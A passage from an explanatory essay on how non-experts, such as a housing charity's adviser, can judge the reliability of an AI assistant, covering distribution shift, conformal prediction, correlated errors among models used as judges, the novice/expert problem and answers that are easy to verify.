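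GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, got 95.9% on the original test. Its reliable@10 score was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. With an independent 95.9% chance of passing each of the ten versions, it would have scored 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, so its failures seem to have been concentrated on certain instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, fell by 54.7%. Accuracy was also an imperfect guide to reliability, since Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original test and 7th on the stricter measure.

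Newer models probably do better, and word limits are very different from housing law. Some of the versions also changed the task slightly, so the drop is not due to wording alone. Still, the adviser can use the same idea by asking the assistant a tenant's question in two or three different ways. If the facts stay the same but the advice changes, at least one answer must be wrong or incomplete.

### Opposite bounds

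Let s(C) be a system's success rate in configuration C, and let s* be the highest rate that any configuration could achieve. Then, for every configuration,

s(C) ≤ s*.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs to consider the best performance anyone could get from it, because a determined user may find a better configuration than the evaluator did. Ruling out the danger requires an upper bound on that performance. A test provides only a lower bound, so a poor result is reassuring only if there is good reason to think that nobody could do much better.

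The adviser needs a lower bound on s(C₀), where C₀ is the configuration the charity runs, and a high s* doesn't provide one. Suppose a consultant rebuilt the assistant with a better database and it then got 90% of eviction questions right. The adviser would still be using the version that gets 40% right. The evaluator would consider 40% an underestimate of the system's best performance, but it is the correct figure for the adviser until the charity installs the new version.

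The adviser's bound is much easier to obtain, by applying the methods for selective risk to the solicitor's marks. For deposits, 285 right answers out of 300 give 95% confidence that the success rate is at least about 92%, provided future questions resemble past ones. The calculation should count the first answer to each question, not the best of several.

The evaluator has no comparable method. Improving the setup until the gains run out can still miss the system's best performance. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's scores leveled off at about 63% as its reasoning effort increased, and an evaluator who tried nothing else might have taken that for the ceiling. Letting the model keep its reasoning raised the score to almost 100%. Liu describes a way to calculate lower and upper limits on what a system can do within a fixed budget, but the upper limit assumes that the evaluator has already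 found a nearly optimal way to use the system on each test problem, which is what is in doubt.

### What published studies leave out

Someone who looks up how well "AI" handles legal questions may find a study of a weak model in a basic setup. To see how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large database of academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. They compared each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

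The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, which is one major version and one tier above it. The median gap also grew by about 4 points a year. These figures depend partly on estimated dates, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers examined gave a test date. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. So the direction of the finding seems secure, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

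The missing details are a bigger problem for an overseer. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all abstracts (52.5%, after a correction for classification errors) drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning option, tools or web search, whose abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads the article can't tell from it how the model was tested.

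Several small handicaps can add up. If nine aspects of a setup each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the whole setup preserves 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, it preserves 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real effects are not independent. For example, low reasoning effort severely reduced Astra's scores on one harness but barely affected them on the other. The audit also does not show that any particular conclusion is wrong, because the researchers did not repeat the tests with stronger models.

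They propose a 13-item checklist for authors, called VERSIO-AI. For an overseer deciding whether a result applies to the system at hand, a useful report would state at least:

- the exact model and version, and the date of the test
- whether reasoning was on, and at what level of effort
- the tools and databases available, and what the harness let the model remember
- the full prompt, with any examples, and the sampling settings
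- the number of attempts at each question, and how the testers chose among them
- the source of the questions, and what counted as a right answer
- the time and money each answer took.

With these details, the adviser or the charity's supplier can compare the tested configuration with the one in use. A study of an old, small model without tools may be a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026, but it is still relevant to a charity whose assistant uses the same setup.

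## Whether measured reliability survives a change of questions or of system

The solicitor marked one assistant's answers to tenants' past questions. The proposals differ on how much those marks reveal once the questions or the assistant change. The guarantees of selective classification and conformal prediction hold only for new questions from the same source, answered by the same assistant in the same configuration. Researchers who measure abilities hope their results will apply more widely, because an ability, unlike an average score, should not depend on which questions are asked. Zhou and colleagues' results only partly support this hope, since demand levels predicted success less well on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks.

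Other researchers take a middle position. They think a measurement can survive a change if somebody knows what kind of change it was.

### Four kinds of change

Let x be a tenant's question and y its right answer. Let p(x) be how common the question is, and p(y | x) the probability that y is the right answer.

If the charity opens an office in a university town, more students will ask about shared houses. The mix of questions, p(x), changes, but each question has the same answer as before. This is covariate shift, as with the deposit questions written in text-message spelling.

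It may also get the same kinds of client in different proportions, which is an example of label shift. If more lodgers seek advice, "lodger" is more often the right answer to the question of what agreement someone has, so p(y) changes. But lodgers still describe their homes as they always have, so p(x | y) stays the same.

A new statute changes the right answers, p(y | x), though tenants may keep asking in the same words. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* reports a similar case in medicine, where a revised guideline had changed the recommended treatment. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training data predated the revision, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which all answered over 90% of the questions correctly. The paper attributes the difference to the age of the training data. This is plausible, but the newer models are also better in general,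 so the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

Finally, the system may change while the questions and answers stay the same. The supplier may install a new model, edit the prompt or alter a setting to save money, possibly without telling the charity.

### Three months that look identical

Suppose the assistant has one simple job, which is to decide whether someone is a lodger, who lives with the landlord, or an assured tenant. It answers "lodger" whenever a message mentions a shared kitchen. This rule makes mistakes, because some assured tenants share a kitchen with housemates and some lodgers don't mention theirs. The solicitor has checked 1,000 past messages:

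| | Lodger | Assured tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a shared kitchen | 120 | 80 |
| Does not mention one | 80 | 720 |

The assistant got 120 + 720 = 840 of these right, or 84%. This month 40% of messages mention a shared kitchen, up from 20%, and nobody has checked the answers. At least three explanations fit:

| What has changed | What has stayed the same | Accuracy this month |
|---|---|---|
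| More people who share kitchens write in | 60% of those who mention a kitchen are lodgers, and 10% of the others | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78% |
| More lodgers write in | 60% of lodgers mention a kitchen, and 10% of assured tenants | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 72% |
| A new statute makes every lodger an assured tenant | The assistant's rule | 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 100% = 60% |

In the second row, the share of lodgers, q, must satisfy 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.4, which gives q = 60%. The adviser sees the same messages and answers in all three cases, so any estimate based on them will be the same in each case and can be right in at most one.

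Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove the general result for an overseer who knows everything about the past questions and their answers, and everything about the new questions except their answers. The overseer can work out any given system's accuracy on the new questions if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possibility for p(y | x), the probability of each answer given a new question.

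Working out a system's accuracy on new questions is, in general, as hard as working out the best possible answers to them. It is no harder, because anyone who knows the right answers can count the errors. To see why it is no easier, suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that two accounts of the new questions fit everything the overseer knows but disagree about some of the answers. A system that, on those questions, always gives the answer that is more probable under the second account than under the first will be more accurate if the second account is true than if the first is. The new questions look the same either way, so no calculation from them can give the right accuracy in both cases.

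### Estimating accuracy without checked answers

The theorem rules out a method that works for every kind of shift, but a method can still do well on the shifts that usually occur. Garg and colleagues call their method average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of past answers above it equals the past accuracy, then estimates the new accuracy as the share of new answers above that threshold.

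In the charity's full file of 1,000 answers, 80% were right and 80% scored above 50, so the threshold is 50. If 700 of the next 1,000 drafts score above 50, the estimated accuracy is 70%. In the file, 88 answers above the threshold were wrong and 88 below it were right, and the method assumes that these two numbers will stay equal to each other. A new statute would break that assumption by making confident answers wrong without lowering their scores.

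Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers. On new versions of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points for four other methods. On four datasets with pictures of subtypes missing from the training data, its average errors were 7 to 18 points. Several of the weaker methods need the model's confidence to be calibrated on the new data, and Garg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and others as evidence that it usually isn't.

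Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tried something similar with nine language models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. They measured each model's uncertainty about each token of an answer, and trained a small classifier on two sets of marked questions to predict from these measurements whether the answer was right. They then averaged the classifier's predictions to estimate accuracy on eight other sets, all in mathematics or science.

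When one training set was very easy and the other very hard, the estimates were off by an average of 3 points (Phi-3.5-mini) to 15 points (GPT-OSS 20B). With two sets of middling difficulty, they were off by 9 to 19 points. Across many versions of the method, training on four sets instead of one reduced the median error from 20–27 points to 6–16 points, depending on the model.

The estimates could be accurate even when the classifier barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because its mistakes on individual answers tended to cancel out. The charity might therefore learn that its assistant was less accurate one month without learning which drafts were wrong. However, the right answers to these mathematics and science questions do not change, so the results are little help in judging how well the method would work after a new statute changed the right answers.

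It is easier to detect that something has changed than to measure its effect. Saeed and colleagues compare the answers a model gives in each window of 50 questions with the answers it used to give. If the assistant used to say "lodger" 20% of the time, the charity would expect 10 such answers in 50. If it gets 20, the usual chi-squared statistic is

(20 − 10)²/10 + (30 − 40)²/40 = 12.5,

and chance alone would push it above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, a test of this kind caught 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of right answers, which detectors based on confidence or on the text had missed. It would also have sounded the alarm in all three of the months above, without showing whether accuracy was now 78%, 72% or 60%.

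### What happens to the guarantees

Lin and colleagues measured how much worse conformal prediction works when the subject changes. They took multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, set the cut-off on one subject for a target hit rate of 90%, and applied it to another. They tested 16 older open models on 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Every model's hit rate fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell below 90% on more than half of them. An overseer who calibrated an assistant on contract law and then used it for tenancy questions would be taking a similar risk.

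Changing a system's settings can lower the hit rate more than changing the subject of the questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models in twelve configurations. They varied *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and *temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they chose one configuration for use, with heavy quantization and a temperature of 0.5. With the questions and trained models unchanged, the hit rate averaged 90.2% when they set the cut-off in that same configuration, but averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8% when they set it in one of the other eleven.

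In the housing example, at a temperature of 1, the assistant gave tenant B a 70% chance of being an assured tenant and a 20% chance of being a lodger, and the cut-off admitted to the set every option with at least 15%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%. "Assured" rises to about 92% and "lodger" falls to 7%. The order of the options hasn't changed, but the set now contains only "assured", so it misses the right answer if the tenant is a lodger. Raising the temperature to 2 has the opposite effect, and tenant C's set would grow from three options to four.

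The effect also varied between models and datasets. The same mismatch could leave the hit rate far below its target in one case and push it above the target in another. So an overseer can't apply a standard correction and has to know which settings the supplier used.

Even with the same model and settings, other text in the prompt can break a guarantee. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set a cut-off using four open models that answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then added to the same questions an invented conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. The hit rate fell from 90% to 74%, because the models moved probability from the right answer to the agents' answer. When the invented agents all gave the right answer, the hit rate rose to about 94%. The charity's assistant might be affected in the same way if it reads earlier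 case notes that all repeat the same mistake about the tenancy.

Confidence thresholds also fail under shift, though less often with a better score. Saeed and colleagues aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions and tested three small models under nine or ten kinds of shift, such as new subjects, unbalanced mixes and reworded options. When the score was the model's highest probability, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. When the score was trained to predict errors, partly on two unrelated datasets standing in for future shifts, the error rate exceeded the target in only 3 to 5 tests. Even without a shift, the guarantee allows the error rate to exceed the target 10% of the time, or in about 3 of 27 tests, so the trained score came close to meeting the guarantee.

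Saeed and colleagues deliberately kept measures of a question's unfamiliarity out of this score. Unfamiliar questions often got wrong answers under some shifts but were easy under others, and some of the confident errors were on questions that looked familiar. Saeed and colleagues also state that no guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen.

### Reweighting past questions

The most direct repair is to count each past question as often as it would occur among the new ones. With ℓ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

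error rate on new questions = average of w × ℓ over past questions,

where the weight w is

- p_new(x) / p_old(x) if the mix of questions has changed but their right answers have not (covariate shift)
- p_new(y) / p_old(y) if the mix of right answers has changed but the questions that go with each have not (label shift).

In the kitchen example, suppose more people who share kitchens write in, and messages that mention a kitchen double from 20% to 40% of the total. Each past message that mentions a kitchen then gets a weight of 2. Other messages fall from 80% to 60%, so each past one gets a weight of 0.75. The assistant made 80 errors in each group, so the estimated error rate is (80 × 2 + 80 × 0.75)/1,000 = 22%, which matches the 78% accuracy in the table.

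Suppose instead that more lodgers have written in, raising their share from 20% to 60%, while the share of assured tenants has fallen from 80% to 40%. Lodgers then get a weight of 3 and assured tenants a weight of 0.5. The estimated error rate is (80 × 3 + 80 × 0.5)/1,000 = 28%, or 72% accuracy. Both calculations use the same file and the same new messages, so the charity needs other information to know which one applies.

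Reweighting also requires overlap between the old and new questions. If tenants start asking about houseboats and the file contains no such questions, p_old(x) is zero for them and no weight can correct for the missing data.

Conformal prediction can use the same weights. In the standard method, each of the 99 checked cases counts for a hundredth, and so does the new case, whose unknown score the method treats as infinitely high. In the weighted version, checked case i counts for

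w_i / (Σ w_j + w_new),

and the cut-off is the lowest score at which these shares add up to 90%. The guarantee then holds under covariate shift, provided the weights are correct.

When the shift is large, weighting leaves few useful cases. A common measure of how many remain is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², where w is the weight of each case. Suppose only 9 of the 99 checked cases mention a shared kitchen, but ten in eleven new ones do. The 9 cases get a weight of 10 and the other 90 a weight of 0.1, so the effective sample size is 99²/900.9, or about 11. A new question that mentions a kitchen gets 10/(99 + 10), or 9.2%, of the total weight. If that share passed 10%, the cut-off would be infinite and the set would have to list every option.

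Weights are also hard to estimate for text, because almost every message is unique. Lin and colleagues convert each question into 384 numbers that summarise its meaning, then train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives a question a probability c of being new, the question's weight is c/(1 − c). To stop a single new question from making the set useless, they replace its weight with the largest weight among the checked cases. Across the MMLU subjects, this raised the median hit rate of all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger. The method requires a batch of new questions, though not their answers, and it loses the exact 90% guarantee.

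Reweighting has no effect when the questions stay the same. In Hu and Su's experiment, every weight would be 1 and the hit rate would still be 74%. Reweighting also has no effect when only the temperature setting changes.

### Bounds that loosen with the shift

What Lin and colleagues can prove for their method is a weaker promise that holds under any kind of shift:

hit rate ≥ 1 − α − Σ π_i × d_i, on average.

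Here π_i is checked case i's share of the total weight. The distance d_i measures how much the pattern of scores would change if case i and the new case swapped places. It ranges from 0, when the swap makes no difference, to 1. If every case is exchangeable with the new one, the sum is zero and the usual guarantee holds. The result extends earlier work by Barber and others, in which the weights had to be fixed in advance.

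This bound can account for a new statute. Suppose 50 of the 99 checked cases came after the statute and have a distance of 0, while the 49 older ones have a distance of 0.2. With equal weights, the hit rate could fall by 49 × 0.01 × 0.2, or about 10 points, so the bound is 80%. If the charity gives each older case a tenth of the weight of a recent one, the possible loss shrinks to about 2 points and the bound rises to 88%. Discarding the older cases would remove the loss but leave fewer cases to calibrate on.

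Nobody can calculate d_i without the right answers to the new questions, so the adviser knows that a larger shift weakens the guarantee, but not by how much. The bound is most useful for deciding which past cases to trust more, for example when a statute's date separates the relevant cases from the rest.

Doula and Mühlhäuser offer a simpler repair for a change of settings. They set a separate cut-off for each configuration the supplier might use, then apply the largest. If the guarantee holds for each configuration separately, it holds whichever one is running. The resulting sets are usually larger than necessary, and the guarantee doesn't cover a configuration that nobody thought to include.

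### Adjusting as the answers come in

The repairs so far make do without answers to the new questions. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, relies on them. After each question it learns whether the set contained the right answer, and adjusts the error rate it aims for next:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − m_t).

Here α is the error rate the overseer wants, α_t is the rate the method uses to build set number t, and m_t is 1 if that set left out the right answer (a miss) and 0 if it included it (a hit). The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.1 points. The changes balance when there is one miss for every nine hits.

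The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T questions,

(misses / T) − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γ × T).

If α_t falls below zero, the set lists every option and can't miss, so α_t rises again and never falls below −0.9%. If α_t starts at 10%, the miss rate over 1,000 questions is at most 10% + 10.9%/(0.01 × 1,000), or about 11.1%. This holds even if the law, the clients or the model changes, because the bound doesn't depend on where the questions come from.

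The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A useless method that listed every option nine times in ten and none the tenth time would also meet it. After a sudden change, the method can also produce a run of misses before its sets become large enough. The charity would also need the right answer to every question soon after the question arrived, so the adviser might as well wait for the solicitor. The solicitor could check a random tenth of cases instead, but the method would then react ten times more slowly, and the limit on misses would apply directly only to the cases checked.

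| Repair | Changes it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by question | new clients | past questions that overlap with the new ones |
| Reweighting by right answer | different mix of cases | each kind of client still asks in the same way |
| Loosening bound | any, but by an unknown amount | a reason to trust some past cases more than others |
| Largest cut-off | new settings | checked cases in every setting the supplier might use |
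| Adaptive conformal inference | any, as a long-run average | right answers soon after the questions |

Checking a fresh random sample of answers is probably the best use of any time the solicitor has, because it can be done without a theory about what has changed. Suppose the solicitor marks 100 of this month's answers about lodgers and finds 60 right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 69%, which rules out both 78% and 72%. If 75 were right, the interval would run from 66% to 82%, and the charity still couldn't tell those two explanations apart, but it would know roughly how far to trust the assistant, which matters more.

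### How quickly published results age

An overseer without a file of checked answers has to rely on published tests, which usually describe a system that has since been replaced. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with one another or with some standard. The median time between the release of the newest model in each publication and the appearance of the results more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell slightly in 2026. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

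Peer review only partly explains why published papers test outdated models. Of the journal articles that had usable dates and appeared after a newer model's release, 80.6% reached the journal when a newer model was already out. Preprints, which researchers post before review, tested models 109 days younger than those in journal submissions, after adjustment for the year and the source of the records. The collection of papers is incomplete and leans towards medicine. An earlier analysis of 5,343 medical papers, which Gabashvili cites, found that the newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication.

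A test result from an older model may still hold for a newer one. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over time and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
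|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the effect or less remains) | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, inventing citations, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | errors on multi-turn instructions, made-up answers in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | models preferring their own work when they act as judges |

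One of the expired findings, from a 2023 study, was that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented citations. Most of the findings Queen and Zou tested had vanished or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. In the 5,343 medical papers, the newest model was typically almost 15 months old when the results were published.

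Most of the expired findings were failures, so a reader of old studies is likely to underestimate what current models can do. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, gives the example of an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but which had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The verdicts describe trends across many models, however, and an expired failure can still be strong in some of them. A charity whose supplier uses a small or old model therefore cannot safely assume that the failure has gone. Made-up answers in niche subjects, a particular danger in housing law, had weakened but not disappeared.

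The charity's own file also goes out of date, but it is easier to update than a published study. If the supplier installs a new model and the law hasn't changed, the right answers stay the same, so the charity can put the 1,000 old questions to the new model and compare its conclusions with the old ones. If 150 conclusions differ and the solicitor originally marked only conclusions, the other 850 marks carry over and the solicitor needs to check only the 150 new answers. After a new statute, the solicitor has to recheck every mark the statute could affect, even if the assistant gives exactly the same answers as before.

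## What to do when nobody can check the answers

Nearly every method so far depends at some point on somebody who can mark answers. The charity's confidence threshold, the cut-off for its sets of answers and the predictor it could train on demand levels all come from the solicitor's 1,000 marks. Suppose the solicitor had set aside another 50 questions because the courts had not yet settled the law. The assistant's accuracy over all 1,050 questions would lie between 76% and 81%, however it did on the extra 50. But its accuracy on those 50 could be anything from 0% to 100%, and nobody could use the other marks to narrow that range without assuming the two groups of questions are alike.

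A sceptic would say that this gap falls where advice matters most. An adviser can look up where to find a form. People most want help with questions that nobody around them can answer, such as whether an untested defence would succeed in court, and these often have no known answer to check against. The problem also grows as AI systems improve, because more of their useful answers will be beyond what any available expert can check.

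Marking answers takes a lot of work even when experts are available. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,042 questions. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, three specialists reviewed them, and 93% needed at least one edit before approval. One question still passed review with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The 15 models tested then produced 11,055 free-text answers, far too many for experts to mark, so other AI models marked them and the legal experts scored only a sample.

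AI markers save less work than they seem to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model used as a marker inflates the scores of less accurate models, because it accepts the mistakes it would have made itself. It also marks down more accurate models for being right where it is wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a marker is no more capable than the system it marks, no statistical correction can reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than half. A charity that needed 1,000 expert marks would still need at least 500.

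### Goldman's novice

People faced this problem with human experts long before AI. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert.

Alvin Goldman separates *esoteric* statements, which only someone with the expertise can judge, from *exoteric* ones, which a novice can check. Suppose an AI assistant tells an adviser who doesn't know housing law that an eviction notice is invalid because the landlord never registered the deposit. The adviser can find out whether the landlord registered it, but can't judge whether failing to do so invalidates the notice. Most expert arguments mix the two kinds of statement, so a novice can seldom check every step.

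Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice who can't judge an argument's premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that quickness and polish can come from practice in debating. Language models have that polish on every subject. In the Colombian study, models that gave more relevant answers tended to be less correct (rank correlation −0.46). Qwen2.5 72B scored highest for relevance, at 0.82 out of 1, but only 0.34 for correctness.

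Credentials work for people because someone who passes a law exam has usually learned a good deal that the exam did not cover. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option on 90.5% of Manrique and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but its free-text answers scored 0.447 out of 1 for correctness, which measures agreement with an expert's answer rather than the percentage of right answers. Only about half of the legal provisions cited by the models tested were correct. The multiple-choice and free-text results ranked the models in almost the same order, so an exam score can help the charity choose an assistant, but not decide how far to rely on it.

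As an example of how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assistant earns no fee from the tenant or the landlord, but its developer profits from satisfied users, and people like confident answers. Every large developer has much the same interest, so it is a weak reason to prefer one model's answer to another's, but a better reason to discount developers' reports of their own test scores.

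Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. The solicitor's file is a track record, but a solicitor was needed to produce it. A novice can compile a record alone only if novices can eventually check the answers, as they can with some forecasts.

### When several models agree

The remaining kind of evidence, agreement, is the easiest for an adviser to collect, since asking three chatbots takes a minute. Goldman's warning is the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. In general, if expert X asserts something and expert Y agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by

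P(Y agrees with X | it is true) / P(Y agrees with X | it is false).

If Y is just as likely to follow X into error as into truth, the ratio is 1 and the second opinion is worthless.

Suppose two assistants judge whether eviction notices are valid, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of notices and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the second assistant repeats half of the first one's errors, they are both right on 70% and both wrong on 10%, so when they agree they are right 87.5% of the time. If it repeats all of them, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, the same as either assistant alone.

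In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent experts is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. With AI models the issue is at least partly empirical, because researchers can measure how often the models make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the results of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the Colombian questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.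 At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a novice has no way to tell which one.

Kohli estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items on how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

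k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13), and adding more models of the same sort could never raise that number above 2.6 (1 / 0.391). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority label. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel's majority was right on only 72% of all items.

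Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group is wrong on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

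An obvious remedy is to combine models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps so little. The chance that two checkers both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For the two assistants that share half their errors, ρ is 0.375, and the formula gives 0.04 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 10%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%. Halving each assistant's error rate would reduce it to 4.4%. In tests of 15 models that used readings of their internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activity, it rose slightly.

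Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way for an overseer to find some shared errors without any marked answers. The overseer puts a claim and its opposite to both models separately, for example that a notice is valid and that it is invalid. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If, out of 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim in ten and also accept the true one in six of those, the adviser can count the six without knowing any law. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the adviser cannot distinguish from agreement on the truth. The count is therefore only a minimum for the models' shared errors, and two models that never contradict themselves could have a count of zero and still share many.

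When two assistants contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is more useful to the adviser than agreement. Agreement justifies somewhat more confidence than a single answer, but much less than agreement between two solicitors who worked separately.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Goldman's five tests are all ways to judge the expert. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that a novice could instead try to settle the issue directly, but calls this extremely unpromising because experts have the advantage of their training. Some answers, however, are easy to check even though they are hard to find, and for those the system's general competence hardly matters.

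One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which involve only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a rule stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule is reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output.

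In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant is −2 everywhere, but three inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The third number in the output comes from the formula

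2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The first input gives 0 because x is 0, the second gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the third gives −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. The other two formulas are longer but take only a few more lines to work out, and an algebra program can compute the determinant. Finding the rule was harder. A polynomial of this size has 120 adjustable coefficients, and about 1,300 terms have to cancel to make the determinant constant, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

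An overseer who checks a counterexample by doing the arithmetic doesn't need to know how often Claude is right about algebra. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that a couple of days after a counterexample to a conjecture was announced, Claude was asked whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open, presumably because its training data predated the discovery. An overseer who relied on this answer would have rejected a correct result.

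Most theorems need a long proof, not just one example, and few people can follow such proofs. A person or an AI system can rewrite the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle then confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Lean versions of the Jacobian counterexample appeared on the day it was announced, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked it independently in Isabelle.

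A lay overseer still has to trust that the proof checker works, that nobody has slipped in an extra assumption, and that the formal statement matches what people meant. Checking the proof in two different programs reduces the risk from a fault in either one. Suppose the law requires two months' notice, and a program proves that every notice in a batch gives at least 60 days. A notice served on 1 July that expires on 30 August gives 60 days but not two months, so the tenant gets the wrong advice even though the proof contains no error. A solicitor has to confirm that the formal rule matches the law, but only once, not for every notice.

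The overseer also has to know which cases the result covers. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open. A headline calling the conjecture false would mislead someone who needed the two-dimensional case.

Little of the charity's work comes with proofs. The adviser can check dates and sums, and can look up whether a statute the assistant cites exists. Looking it up would expose an invented statute, but not a real one that doesn't apply to the tenancy.

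### Forecasts that come due

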